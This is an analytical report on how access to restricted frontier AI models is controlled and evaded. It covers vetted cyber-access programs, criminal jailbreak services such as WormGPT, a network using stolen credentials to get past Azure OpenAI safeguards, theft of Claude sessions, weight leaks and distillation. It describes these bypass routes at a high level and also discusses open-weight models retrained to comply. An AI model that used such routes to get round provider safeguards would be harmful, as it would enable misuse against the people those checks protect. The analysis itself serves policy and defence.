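By November Anthropic was selling one model in two forms, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards and is limited to approved customers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists both at the same price. Mythos Preview had cost about three times as much once the initial free credits ran out. Because approved customers now pay nothing extra for the looser safeguards, an outsider who wants them would be paying only for someone else's approval. Approved users could therefore profit from lending out their access, and the controls have to rely on checks, records and the threat of removal.

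The difference between the two forms has narrowed. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the public version can now look for software vulnerabilities, which its predecessor's safeguards often blocked. Requests to develop exploits, or to test a system by attacking it, still go to a weaker Opus model.

Security professionals who need more access can apply to a program that Anthropic reorganized into three tiers in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the conditions.

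| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized attacks on systems to test them | The same for power grids, flight systems or bank transfers |
| People covered | No default limit for organizations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
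| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Every applicant has to pass an identity or business check and describe the work. Red Team applicants must also show that they do this work professionally. An established testing firm can cite a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without these needs a business registration at least a year old, at least two testers with professional certificates, public information about its services, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year. Both upper tiers require background checks on staff. However, Anthropic asks organizations to attest to their security controls, which is a weaker check than inspecting them.

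Several of the rules affect resale. API keys for Defense Access expire within seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working, and from December 15 the tier will not allow API keys at all. An organization that exceeds its user limit loses the program's access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Approved customers may use the program only for their own security work unless Anthropic separately approves a service for clients. In the services approved so far, clients receive a finished report or patch and never type requests to the model, so they have no access to pass on.

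The limits on users reduce the risk of a leak less than they appear to. Existing Glasswing members are moving to the Specialized tier, and if about 200 organizations each filled 25 seats, 5,000 people would have access. If each person had the invented 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a leak in a year, the probability of at least one leak that year would be about 39%.

Anthropic's usual 30-day record-keeping also applies to these models, but organizations with an existing exemption can use them internally without Anthropic storing their conversations. Anthropic is developing a system that would store the records on the customer's own cloud, with automated monitoring and, by default, human review by the customer. This addresses a real complaint about privacy. But if an employee lends out access, the employer would be reviewing the evidence, and it may be less eager than Anthropic to find a problem.

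If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it can review, narrow or withdraw access at any time and at its sole discretion. Serving clients without approval is grounds for removal. Rejected applicants can keep using the public models and may reapply after seven days.

OpenAI started with a more open approach. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described plans to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams a more permissive model after verifying them. OpenAI later split this program in two, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, while Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6-Cyber.

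OpenAI's checks resemble Anthropic's. It considers an applicant's identity, intended use and risk, and it accepts requests only for systems that the user owns or has permission to test. Individual members have had to log in with hardware security keys since September 1, according to The National CIO Review's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*. Needing a physical device makes an account harder to steal and more awkward to share at a distance. OpenAI also lists monitoring and legal attestations among its controls, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In its application form for companies, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, OpenAI says that the extra checks should greatly reduce the risk of harm but that it does not expect them to prevent all misuse.

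### Small defenders and foreign researchers

Vetting lets AI companies decide who gets the best tools for defense. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Large companies can lobby more easily than small ones. Defenders outside the programs also had trouble with the public models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many were seeing high refusal rates across frontier models.

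The companies answer that defenders can benefit from a restricted model without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that customers on its Enterprise plans could have Mythos scan their code and suggest fixes, and that security companies would build the model into their products. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits.

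This works fairly well for a small hospital or bank, which mainly needs someone to find and repair its flaws. It is less helpful to an independent tester, whose job is to attack systems with the owner's permission. An individual can get Defense Access with an ordinary paid subscription but cannot apply for the Red Team tier. A new testing firm may have to wait until its registration is a year old.

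Foreign researchers have a stronger complaint, because their access can depend on the country they work in, which they can do little about. At first, only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to admit others. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch", according to Sobhan. Under the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic considers the legal environment an applicant works in, the risk of diversion, and the risk that the applicant could be compelled to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable, but they can also count against honest researchers.

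Biologists and chemists waited longer than security teams for access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said they would still be limited to Opus models for their professional work while the company set up a program for them with the US government. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through a separate verification program.

At least some excluded researchers have turned to the gray market. The life-science platform that Anthropic closed in May served people in unsupported regions, where neither of the company's verification programs offers a lawful alternative.

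## Jailbreak services and stolen accounts

A security-testing company can apply for a model with fewer safeguards, but someone who wants help with ransomware or fake nude pictures of a celebrity can't. Since 2023, sellers on criminal forums have offered these customers jailbreak services that supposedly answer anything. Other sellers offer stolen access to ordinary accounts. A stolen account usually leaves the model's safeguards in place, but the user avoids the usage bill and the activity appears under someone else's name.

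### WormGPT and its imitators

Lin, Liao and colleagues published the first academic measurement of jailbreak services in *Malla* (2024). They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums and found 25 that advertised 14 services between them. The first of these listings, for CodeGPT, appeared in April 2023, and the number of listings rose from two to 12 over July and August. Sellers promised malicious code, scam websites and phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money.

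The researchers also tried to buy the services they found. They obtained nine, paying for seven, but three other sellers took their money and delivered nothing.

| Service | Advertised price, 2023 | What the researchers received |
|---|---|---|
| BLACKHATGPT | $199 a month | Nothing |
| WormGPT | €109 a month | Nothing |
| FraudGPT | €90 a month | Nothing |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 |
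| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 |
| WolfGPT | $150 | An older OpenAI model |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | An older OpenAI model |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | Apparently an altered open-weight model |

Paying more or choosing a well-known service did not protect buyers from being cheated. BLACKHATGPT was the most expensive service in the study, and WormGPT was the best known. Other customers also complained on forums that WormGPT had cheated them. But sellers may have treated the researchers worse than they treat ordinary criminals. One seller refused to deal with them after they asked what its product could do.

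Most of the working services were OpenAI models under a new name, so the sellers depended on OpenAI. When the company retired two older models on January 4, 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. Two more services disappeared when their websites shut down, and by March only four of the nine still worked. Yet 24 of the 25 advertisements were still up, so counting advertisements overestimates the size of this market.

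Lin and colleagues also traced payments to WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses. The addresses received $28,325 in just under eight weeks, equal to roughly 240 monthly subscriptions at the advertised price. That is a good income for one or two people but little evidence of mass demand. The seller then announced that the project was closing because of press attention, but its sales page was still online in June 2024.

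WormGPT and its imitators also had to compete with free products. The researchers found 198 chatbots on two public hosting sites, Poe and FlowGPT, that would produce at least some malicious material. Those on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots. Months after the researchers reported them, 150 of the 198 were still available. Demand for forbidden answers was therefore much larger when they were free, though some of those users were probably only curious.

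### Old brands and borrowed models

Sellers still depend heavily on the companies whose safeguards they claim to have removed. According to Rapid7, a security company, FraudGPT remains a staple of the underground market in 2026 but is now a thin layer over jailbroken commercial models. A newer service, Xanthorox, has a website, a GitHub page and video tutorials. Its developer claims that it runs on custom-built models and needs no outside provider, according to Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*.

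That claim was false. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported that Xanthorox ran on several commercial and third-party AI products, including Google's own Gemini. Google disabled the accounts and projects it found. The group concluded that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on mature ones. Google has unusually good evidence about Xanthorox because some of the traffic passed through its systems. For the same reason, it is more likely to discover services that use Gemini than ones that run on a private computer.

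Some sellers and users run models themselves. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched three underground forums for the names of "uncensored" models, meaning open-weight models without the usual safeguards. It found 32 relevant listings, 20 of which promoted applications built on such models. In the other 12, skilled users explained how to run a model locally as an alternative to paying for a criminal service. The search could not find sellers who hid the name of their model, so it doesn't show what share of the market uses open-weight models.

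Security companies describe a growing trade. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2025 that the market for illicit AI tools had matured that year, with products for less skilled buyers, and Trellix's *Weaponized AI* describes increasing commercial maturity in 2026. Both companies sell protection against these tools, and a professional-looking advertisement is weak evidence that a product works. Rapid7 notes that few people have independently verified what GhostGPT, a popular service, can do. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 test purchases, so the current rate of fraud is unknown.

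### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The best-documented attempt to shut down a jailbreak service began in December 2024, when Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft calls the network behind the service Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that members used stolen customer credentials to reach the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, and bypassed its safeguards to make thousands of harmful images.

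Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools, and providers adapted and supplied them to users, often with different tiers of service and payment. The network used credentials that customers had accidentally made public online. Many of the resulting images were sexual pictures of celebrities made without their consent.

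The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, members speculated about whom Microsoft would identify, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others apparently wrote to those lawyers to blame fellow members. An anonymous accuser alleged in one message that a single relay server had more than 3,500 users, but this is weak evidence of the number of customers.

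In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants in a civil suit: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Its claims against them are allegations, not court findings. Microsoft had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad.

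Microsoft presents the infighting as proof of a powerful deterrent effect. It shows that some members were frightened within weeks, but it is not much evidence either way on whether their customers stopped. According to the complaint, two of the named defendants ran relays that also reached several other companies' AI services, and a third used what appeared to be stolen Google keys. Customers may therefore not have needed a new supplier. Researchers have tracked sales on online drug markets before and after takedowns, but there seems to be no such study of Storm-2139.

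The wider trade in stolen access continued. A year after Microsoft named the defendants, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a thriving black market in stolen API keys. The security company Sophos found forum sellers offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

### The theft of Claude sessions

In late August 2026, some Claude users found that Anthropic had signed them out and deleted their saved payment cards. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) explains that criminals had infected the users' computers with infostealers, malware that copies passwords and other login data. One victim traced the infection to a pirated game. When someone logs in, a website gives their browser a piece of data called a session token, so that they don't have to log in again at every click. A thief who copies the token can get into the account without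 the password or the code from the user's phone.

Anthropic canceled the stolen sessions and refunded unauthorized charges. It also removed the victims' payment cards because a thief could use them to buy extra usage, according to Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers*. Tom's Guide's *Urgent Claude AI warning* describes another scheme, in which thieves charged gift subscriptions to the victim and resold the codes. Anthropic's response limited the losses, but it couldn't remove the malware from victims' computers. Malware that remains on a computer can steal the next session too, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access*.

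Okta, a company that sells login security, examined a batch of data stolen from 5,871 infected machines. The sellers had posted it for free on Telegram on August 2, as they often do to attract paying subscribers. It contained 561 Anthropic session tokens from 404 of the machines (about 7%), and 164 of the tokens had not expired. Some of those 164 may not have worked, because a provider can cancel a token before it expires. The batch also contained 24 valid API keys for other AI services.

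The victims can lose a lot of money. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) cites a software architect who was billed $25,000 and an organization that was billed nearly $1 million.

Stolen access often ends up with the transfer stations that supply buyers in China, according to research that Engadget cites. Anthropic describes brokers who buy stolen keys and sessions and pass them on to resellers, who use each one until it is exhausted. It also found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap "Claude" access but served a different model. The group's software stole its customers' real Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

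Some technical controls would make stolen access less valuable. Spending caps on API keys limit how much a thief can use, and a business can restrict a key to its own network addresses. A newer method ties a session token to one device so that a copy doesn't work on another. Okta expects this to eventually make a measurable difference, but websites have to add support for it, and few browsers had done so by 2026.

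### Cheap use and forbidden use

Some buyers of stolen access appear to use it only for requests the model would allow. Microsoft's complaint lists seven unnamed users of tools from Storm-2139, a network built around forbidden images. Four allegedly made such images, while the other three had unlawful access but did not appear to use it for anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. These seven are not a representative sample, since Microsoft chose them as the plaintiff.

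Price seems to be the main attraction elsewhere. Kirk describes a discount service, Poison Claude, that ran on free credits from Amazon's cloud business. Its operators accidentally exposed that it had nearly 900 active users. WormGPT received 84 payments in its eight weeks. The figures are three years apart and measure different things, so they are only weak evidence that cheap access is the larger business.

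Some criminals want free computing and a false identity more than they want a model without safeguards. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, had used one victim's API key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, which made the activity appear to come from the key's owner. State-backed groups also look for anonymous access to premium models, according to the May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

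These motives call for different controls. Ending free credits would hurt Poison Claude's customers but have little effect on someone who wants ransomware and is willing to pay. A safeguard that blocks requests for ransomware would hinder that person but hardly affect Poison Claude's customers. Stricter identity checks could even make stolen accounts more valuable, because the legitimate owner has already passed the check.

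### What stronger safeguards do to the trade

Better safeguards make jailbreaks harder to find and cause them to stop working sooner. A seller then has to charge more or offer a service that refuses more often. Eventually an open-weight model with its safeguards removed becomes the better choice for buyers, even if it is less capable. Suppose a criminal would pay up to $100 a month for a frontier model that answered every forbidden request, and up to $60 for an open-weight model that does answer them all. If the jailbreak service and the open-weight model cost the same, the service is the better deal only while it answers more than 60% of the requests.

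Nobody has published the price history needed to test how new safeguards affect the price of jailbreak services. Lin and colleagues found in 2023 that services based on jailbreaks were often cheaper than those based on altered models, but they did not measure how prices responded to a new safeguard. Price increases would also be hard to interpret without test purchases, because some sellers deliver nothing, whatever they charge.

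There is somewhat more evidence that buyers are moving to models they can run themselves. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* describes such a shift in the first half of 2026, with ready-made criminal AI tools widely available for use on private computers. This appears to conflict with Google's finding that criminals rely on commercial models, but both may be right. Modifying an existing open-weight model is far easier than developing a new one, and skilled users may run their own while beginners keep paying for wrappers. Safeguards may be driving the shift, but buyers may also be moving because open-weight models have improved and a model on a private computer sends no records to a provider.

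Anthropic's September 2026 report contains the most encouraging evidence for safeguards. Criminals and spies used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in the cyberattacks Anthropic investigated between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger protections against it. However, Fable had been public only since June, and the findings cover only misuse that Anthropic detected.

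A Russian-speaking criminal group stole API keys from an AI company's testing system, then attacked about 30 other AI companies in roughly four days with the stated goal of getting access to an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach the model failed. But criminals did a lot of damage with the models they could reach. A single French-speaking hacktivist worked entirely on stolen keys for a month and broke into at least 14 organizations in a campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks.

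## Leaked weights, copied models and downloadable substitutes

When a provider cancels a stolen session or closes a reseller's account, the buyer loses access. Someone who has the weights can run the model without an account, so its maker can't cut them off, monitor their use, or add a safeguard to their copy after a new jailbreak appears. People who can't get the weights can train another model on the original model's answers, or download an open-weight model that can do most of the same tasks.

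### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Running a copied model still takes hardware and skill. The weights of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. Holding them in memory would take at least eight data-center chips with 192 gigabytes each, and someone has to make those chips work together. People can rent such machines, but the cloud company then has a record of the rental. Smaller models are much easier to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

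The best-known leak involved Meta's LLaMA models, which the company offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, an anonymous user posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them. By mid-March, a programmer had run the smallest model on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had trained that model to follow instructions for less than $600, using answers from an OpenAI model. In July, Meta let almost anyone download LLaMA's successor, Llama 2.

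In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee at one of its early customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. The copy carried a watermark, which can help a company trace a leak but not undo it.

Both leaks came from people with vetted access, but neither seems to have created much of a market for the files themselves. Anyone who buys a file can give it away, so its price soon falls to nothing. A seller could still charge for running a leaked model, but would have to compete with lawful services running open-weight models of similar quality.

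As of December 2026, no theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to have become public. The people who used Mythos Preview without permission did so on computers that Anthropic or its vendor controlled, and the criminals who searched for an unreleased Claude model never reached it. But a company may not notice that someone has copied its weights, and a government that stole them would probably use them quietly. Such a secret theft would be dangerous, but it would not give access to ordinary buyers whom a provider had refused.

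### Distillation as a way of copying

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without using its weights. A developer can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, and can also use the stronger model to generate practice tasks or grade the weaker model's work. The developer can then sell the new model or publish its weights.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Much of the access came through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with requests from unrelated customers.

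Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses and data attached to the requests, and that some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release during MiniMax's campaign. This is fairly specific evidence that the campaigns took place, although outsiders can't check it.

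The US government took up the accusation on April 23 in a White House memo, NSTM-4, which said that foreign entities, principally in China, were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the government promised in the memo to share information with US companies, develop defensive practices with them and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable, but it imposed no penalties. Defense One (2026) reports that the memo named no companies. The day before the memo, a House committee unanimously passed a bill that would authorize sanctions, according to CNAS (2026).

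Sources disagree about how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. Anthropic says that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* instead attributes Kimi K3 to good work on data, algorithms and architecture. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that Moonshot also points to its own architecture, and that it improved the model again in October, after Anthropic had strengthened its defenses against distillation. The defenses therefore didn't stop Moonshot's progress, but Moonshot may have used answers it had collected earlier or accounts that Anthropic had missed.

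We can't settle the question from the number of exchanges. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, a figure made up for illustration, DeepSeek's 150,000 would contain 300 million tokens. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, but they use answers like these late in training, when a small amount of good material can make a large difference.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who signed the memo, later said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The White House was already complaining about K3 in July, and by the end of that month the public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than five weeks in total, so Moonshot could have used Fable only in the last stage of K3's training. It could have used older Claude models for much longer.

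The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may have affected K3's skills. K3 did well on general tests but badly on hacking, as one would expect of a model trained on Claude's answers, because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about cyberattacks. But K3.1 Pro, which came out in October, did far better at hacking than K3 on Moonshot's own test. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in later training, which used much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). K3's weakness at hacking may therefore have come from how Moonshot had trained it so far, rather than from a limit on what a copied model can do.

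Just Security favors sanctions but concedes that the public record doesn't show how much any particular lab relies on distillation. The House bill would require the government to assess this, which would be useful because most of the evidence so far comes from the companies targeted by distillation.

### How far behind the lawful substitutes are

Most people whom a provider turns away don't need a leaked or distilled copy, because they can lawfully use an open-weight model instead. Whether that model meets their needs depends partly on how far it lags behind frontier models.

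In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score, and counts forward from that day. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. By December 3, 93 days had passed since Fable 5.1 reached that level. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

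Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on December 3 with 368 points, a score no open-weight model had reached. Kimi's lag of 93 days doesn't mean that it will catch up with today's frontier in 93 days. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, makes a similar comparison using Epoch's overall score for each model's cybersecurity skills. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored highest among open-weight models, and closed models had reached that level six to seven months earlier. Moonshot has since published the weights of K3.1 Pro, so the gap may have changed.

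Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A reseller who offered Opus 5.5 at 14% of the official price, the usual rate that Qian found in May, would charge even less, about $0.56 and $2.80. For a Chinese programmer, resold Claude could therefore be both better and cheaper than Kimi. But Kimi is legal, and its customers can be more confident of getting the model they paid for.

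### Open-weight models without safeguards

People whom providers turn away because of their intended use have even more reason to download a model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in one test. Official testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting cyberattacks, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Users of these models may not need a jailbreak, and if a model does refuse, someone with the weights can retrain it to comply.

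A six-month-old model may be good enough for an attacker if it can do the job before defenders fix the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had already published the fixes but hadn't yet delivered them to users. But on 41 harder tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, while the strongest closed models did so on 20 on average.

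The maker of an open-weight model has one good opportunity to limit such abilities, before it publishes the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the older K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained with that material solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. Removing the material doubled the number of tasks the new model failed, but reversed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3.

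Removing material from a model's training data should be harder to undo than training the model to refuse. A model that refuses still has the skill, so a user only has to change its behavior. If the model never learned the skill, the user has to collect suitable material and train the model on it. But a model that is good at programming can work out a lot about software flaws without specific training, which is probably why the released version still scored so high.

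The effect also depends on what other companies publish. Moonshot reports that V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from DeepSeek, scored 85.7% on the same test. Someone choosing a model only for its hacking ability could download that one, so Moonshot's decision lowered the best score available to them from 90.5% to 85.7%, about half the reduction in its own model's score. Even if every other developer makes such cuts, attackers can use the model of the one that doesn't.

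Maier pointed out in October that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures until it published the weights. Outsiders can now test the released model, but they can't verify the size of the reduction unless Moonshot also shares the version trained without the cuts.

### Sytsma's model of why controls weaken

In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026), of the American research institute RAND, presents an economic model of how long controls on a dangerous AI ability can last. In the model, people, companies and governments compare what an ability is worth to them with the cost of acquiring it. Once someone has demonstrated the ability, others can usually reproduce it more cheaply each year, because they have better chips, more efficient algorithms and more published know-how to work with. Acquiring it then becomes worthwhile for more people and organisations. The authorities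 tolerate access for only some of them, so they have to stop a growing number of others. Eventually this burden may exceed what the authorities can sustain, even if they never relax the rules.

Sytsma concludes that a system of control fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. A simplified version of the conditions, which may not match Sytsma's exactly, is that the capability keeps getting cheaper to acquire, the enforcement burden grows with the number of people who want it, and the enforcement budget doesn't keep up. Governments can't do much about the first in the long run, but they can look for cheaper enforcement methods or spend more.

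This version can be written as

enforcement burden = cost of stopping one actor × (actors for whom acquisition pays − actors permitted),

and control fails when the burden exceeds the budget. Suppose that acquiring an ability costs $100 million today and that the cost halves every year. Ten companies would pay that much, and each halving doubles the number of willing buyers. The government permits ten, spends $2 million a year to stop each of the others, and has a budget of $100 million a year.

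| Invented figures | Today | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of acquisition | $100M | $50M | $25M | $12.5M | $6.25M |
| Actors for whom it pays | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Enforcement burden | $0 | $20M | $60M | $140M | $300M |
| Burden if export controls double the cost | $0 | $0 | $20M | $60M | $140M |

Without export controls, the system fails in year 3. Controls that double the cost postpone the failure to year 4. In general, multiplying the cost by m buys

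delay = time the cost takes to halve × log₂ m,

so a delay of three years would require controls that made the ability eight times as expensive. This is why Sytsma expects export controls and limits on cloud access to buy time rather than contain an ability permanently. A method whose cost hardly grows with the number of actors would last much longer.

The example assumes that costs fall smoothly, which fits companies that train their own models but not a leak or an open release. If one of the 40 companies in year 2 published its weights, everyone else's cost would drop at once from $25 million to the price of running the model. Developers such as Moonshot and Amazon spend heavily on models and then give the weights away. So the number of actors who can afford to train a model may matter less than whether any of them will publish it. Hosting companies would still have some control over customers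 who can't run the model themselves. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse.

The example also assumes that controls don't make the cost fall faster. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that American restrictions pushed China to build cheap models of its own. If they are right, the delay would be shorter than the formula gives. Measurements of the lag don't settle this. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the lag in cybersecurity, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had narrowed to between 4 and 7 months. But Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

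Whether a short delay is worth its costs is a separate question. The paper *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the choice between controlled access and broad release. Broad release gives adversaries the ability immediately, while under controlled access they acquire it at a rate λ, so that they wait 1/λ years on average. The model discounts future harm at a rate ρ. The share of the adversaries' harm that control prevents is then

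ρ / (λ + ρ).

If adversaries catch up in six months on average, λ is 2. With a discount rate of 10% a year, control then prevents only about 5% of the harm. If they needed five years, it would prevent a third. Control also slows down defenders, so the paper finds that broad release is better than controlled access if adversaries catch up faster than a certain threshold. If casual misuse is severe enough, or if the irreversibility of a release matters enough, there is no threshold and control is better however fast adversaries catch up.

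The result depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. At a discount rate (ρ) of 10%, a harm five years from now counts more than half as much as the same harm today. But if defenders would fix the relevant flaws within about six months on average, later harm should count for much less, and ρ should be closer to 2. The same six-month lag would then prevent half the harm. A short delay therefore prevents a much larger share of the harm from software flaws that defenders are patching than from a danger that will remain for decades.

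Sytsma recommends using the delay to build defenses and to control the other things people need to cause harm with an AI model's help. Such controls suit biological weapons better than hacking, because making a biological weapon requires materials and laboratory work, while a hacker may need little beyond a computer and a vulnerable target. Even physical inputs can be hard to control. When governments restricted the ingredients of methamphetamine, its makers adapted.

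## Prescription opioids in the United States

Drug users, like drug makers, adapt to restrictions, and some of the best evidence comes from prescription opioids, painkillers such as oxycodone and hydrocodone that have effects similar to heroin's. American deaths from prescription opioid overdoses nearly quadrupled between 1999 and 2010, and in 2014 about 10.3 million people used these drugs for non-medical purposes. Doctors had prescribed many of the pills, so the supply could be restricted at several points. One manufacturer redesigned its pill, Florida closed clinics, some states made doctors check what a patient had already received, and the federal government made one drug harder to prescribe.

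### A pill that was hard to crush

Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin in 1996. Each pill releases oxycodone slowly over 12 hours, but anyone who crushed the original version got the whole dose at once. In 2010 Purdue introduced a version that is difficult to crush or dissolve, and that August it stopped shipping the original to pharmacies. The new pill still relieved pain in patients who swallowed it whole.

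Self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Over the same years the rate of heroin deaths, which had changed little in the previous decade, more than tripled. But Purdue had changed the pill nationwide at once, leaving no unaffected states for comparison, and many states were changing their opioid policies at about the same time.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, addressed this by reasoning that the new pill should have the largest effect where many people had misused the old one. In national surveys from 2004 to 2009, the share of people who had misused OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. They first checked that the redesign had reduced misuse more in the high-misuse states. In the quarter of states with the most misuse, the rate fell by nearly half,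 while in the quarter with the least it rose slightly.

They then fitted an equation to each state's heroin deaths in each year:

heroin death rate = state's usual level + national level that year + δ × state's earlier OxyContin misuse + error.

The first term removes lasting differences between states, and the second removes anything that affected the whole country, such as cheaper heroin. δ, estimated separately for each year, is the number of additional heroin deaths, compared with 2009, for each extra percentage point of earlier misuse. Before the redesign, δ was close to zero in every year, so high-misuse and low-misuse states had followed the same trend in heroin deaths. Afterward, it rose through 2013.

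In a simpler version of the model, each extra percentage point of OxyContin misuse before the redesign led to about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people by 2013. The gap in earlier misuse between Rhode Island and Illinois would therefore mean a difference of about 2.2 deaths per 100,000, twice the average rate before the redesign of about 1.1. Misuse also fell by 0.8 points more for each extra point of earlier misuse. Dividing 2.5 by 0.8 gives about 3.1 additional heroin deaths per 100,000 for each percentage point by which the redesign reduced OxyContin misuse.

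The national rate of heroin deaths rose by 101% between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues estimate that it would have risen by 21% without the redesign, so the redesign could explain as much as 80% of the increase. This figure is less reliable than the comparison between states because it uses a state with no earlier OxyContin misuse as the unaffected case, and no such state existed.

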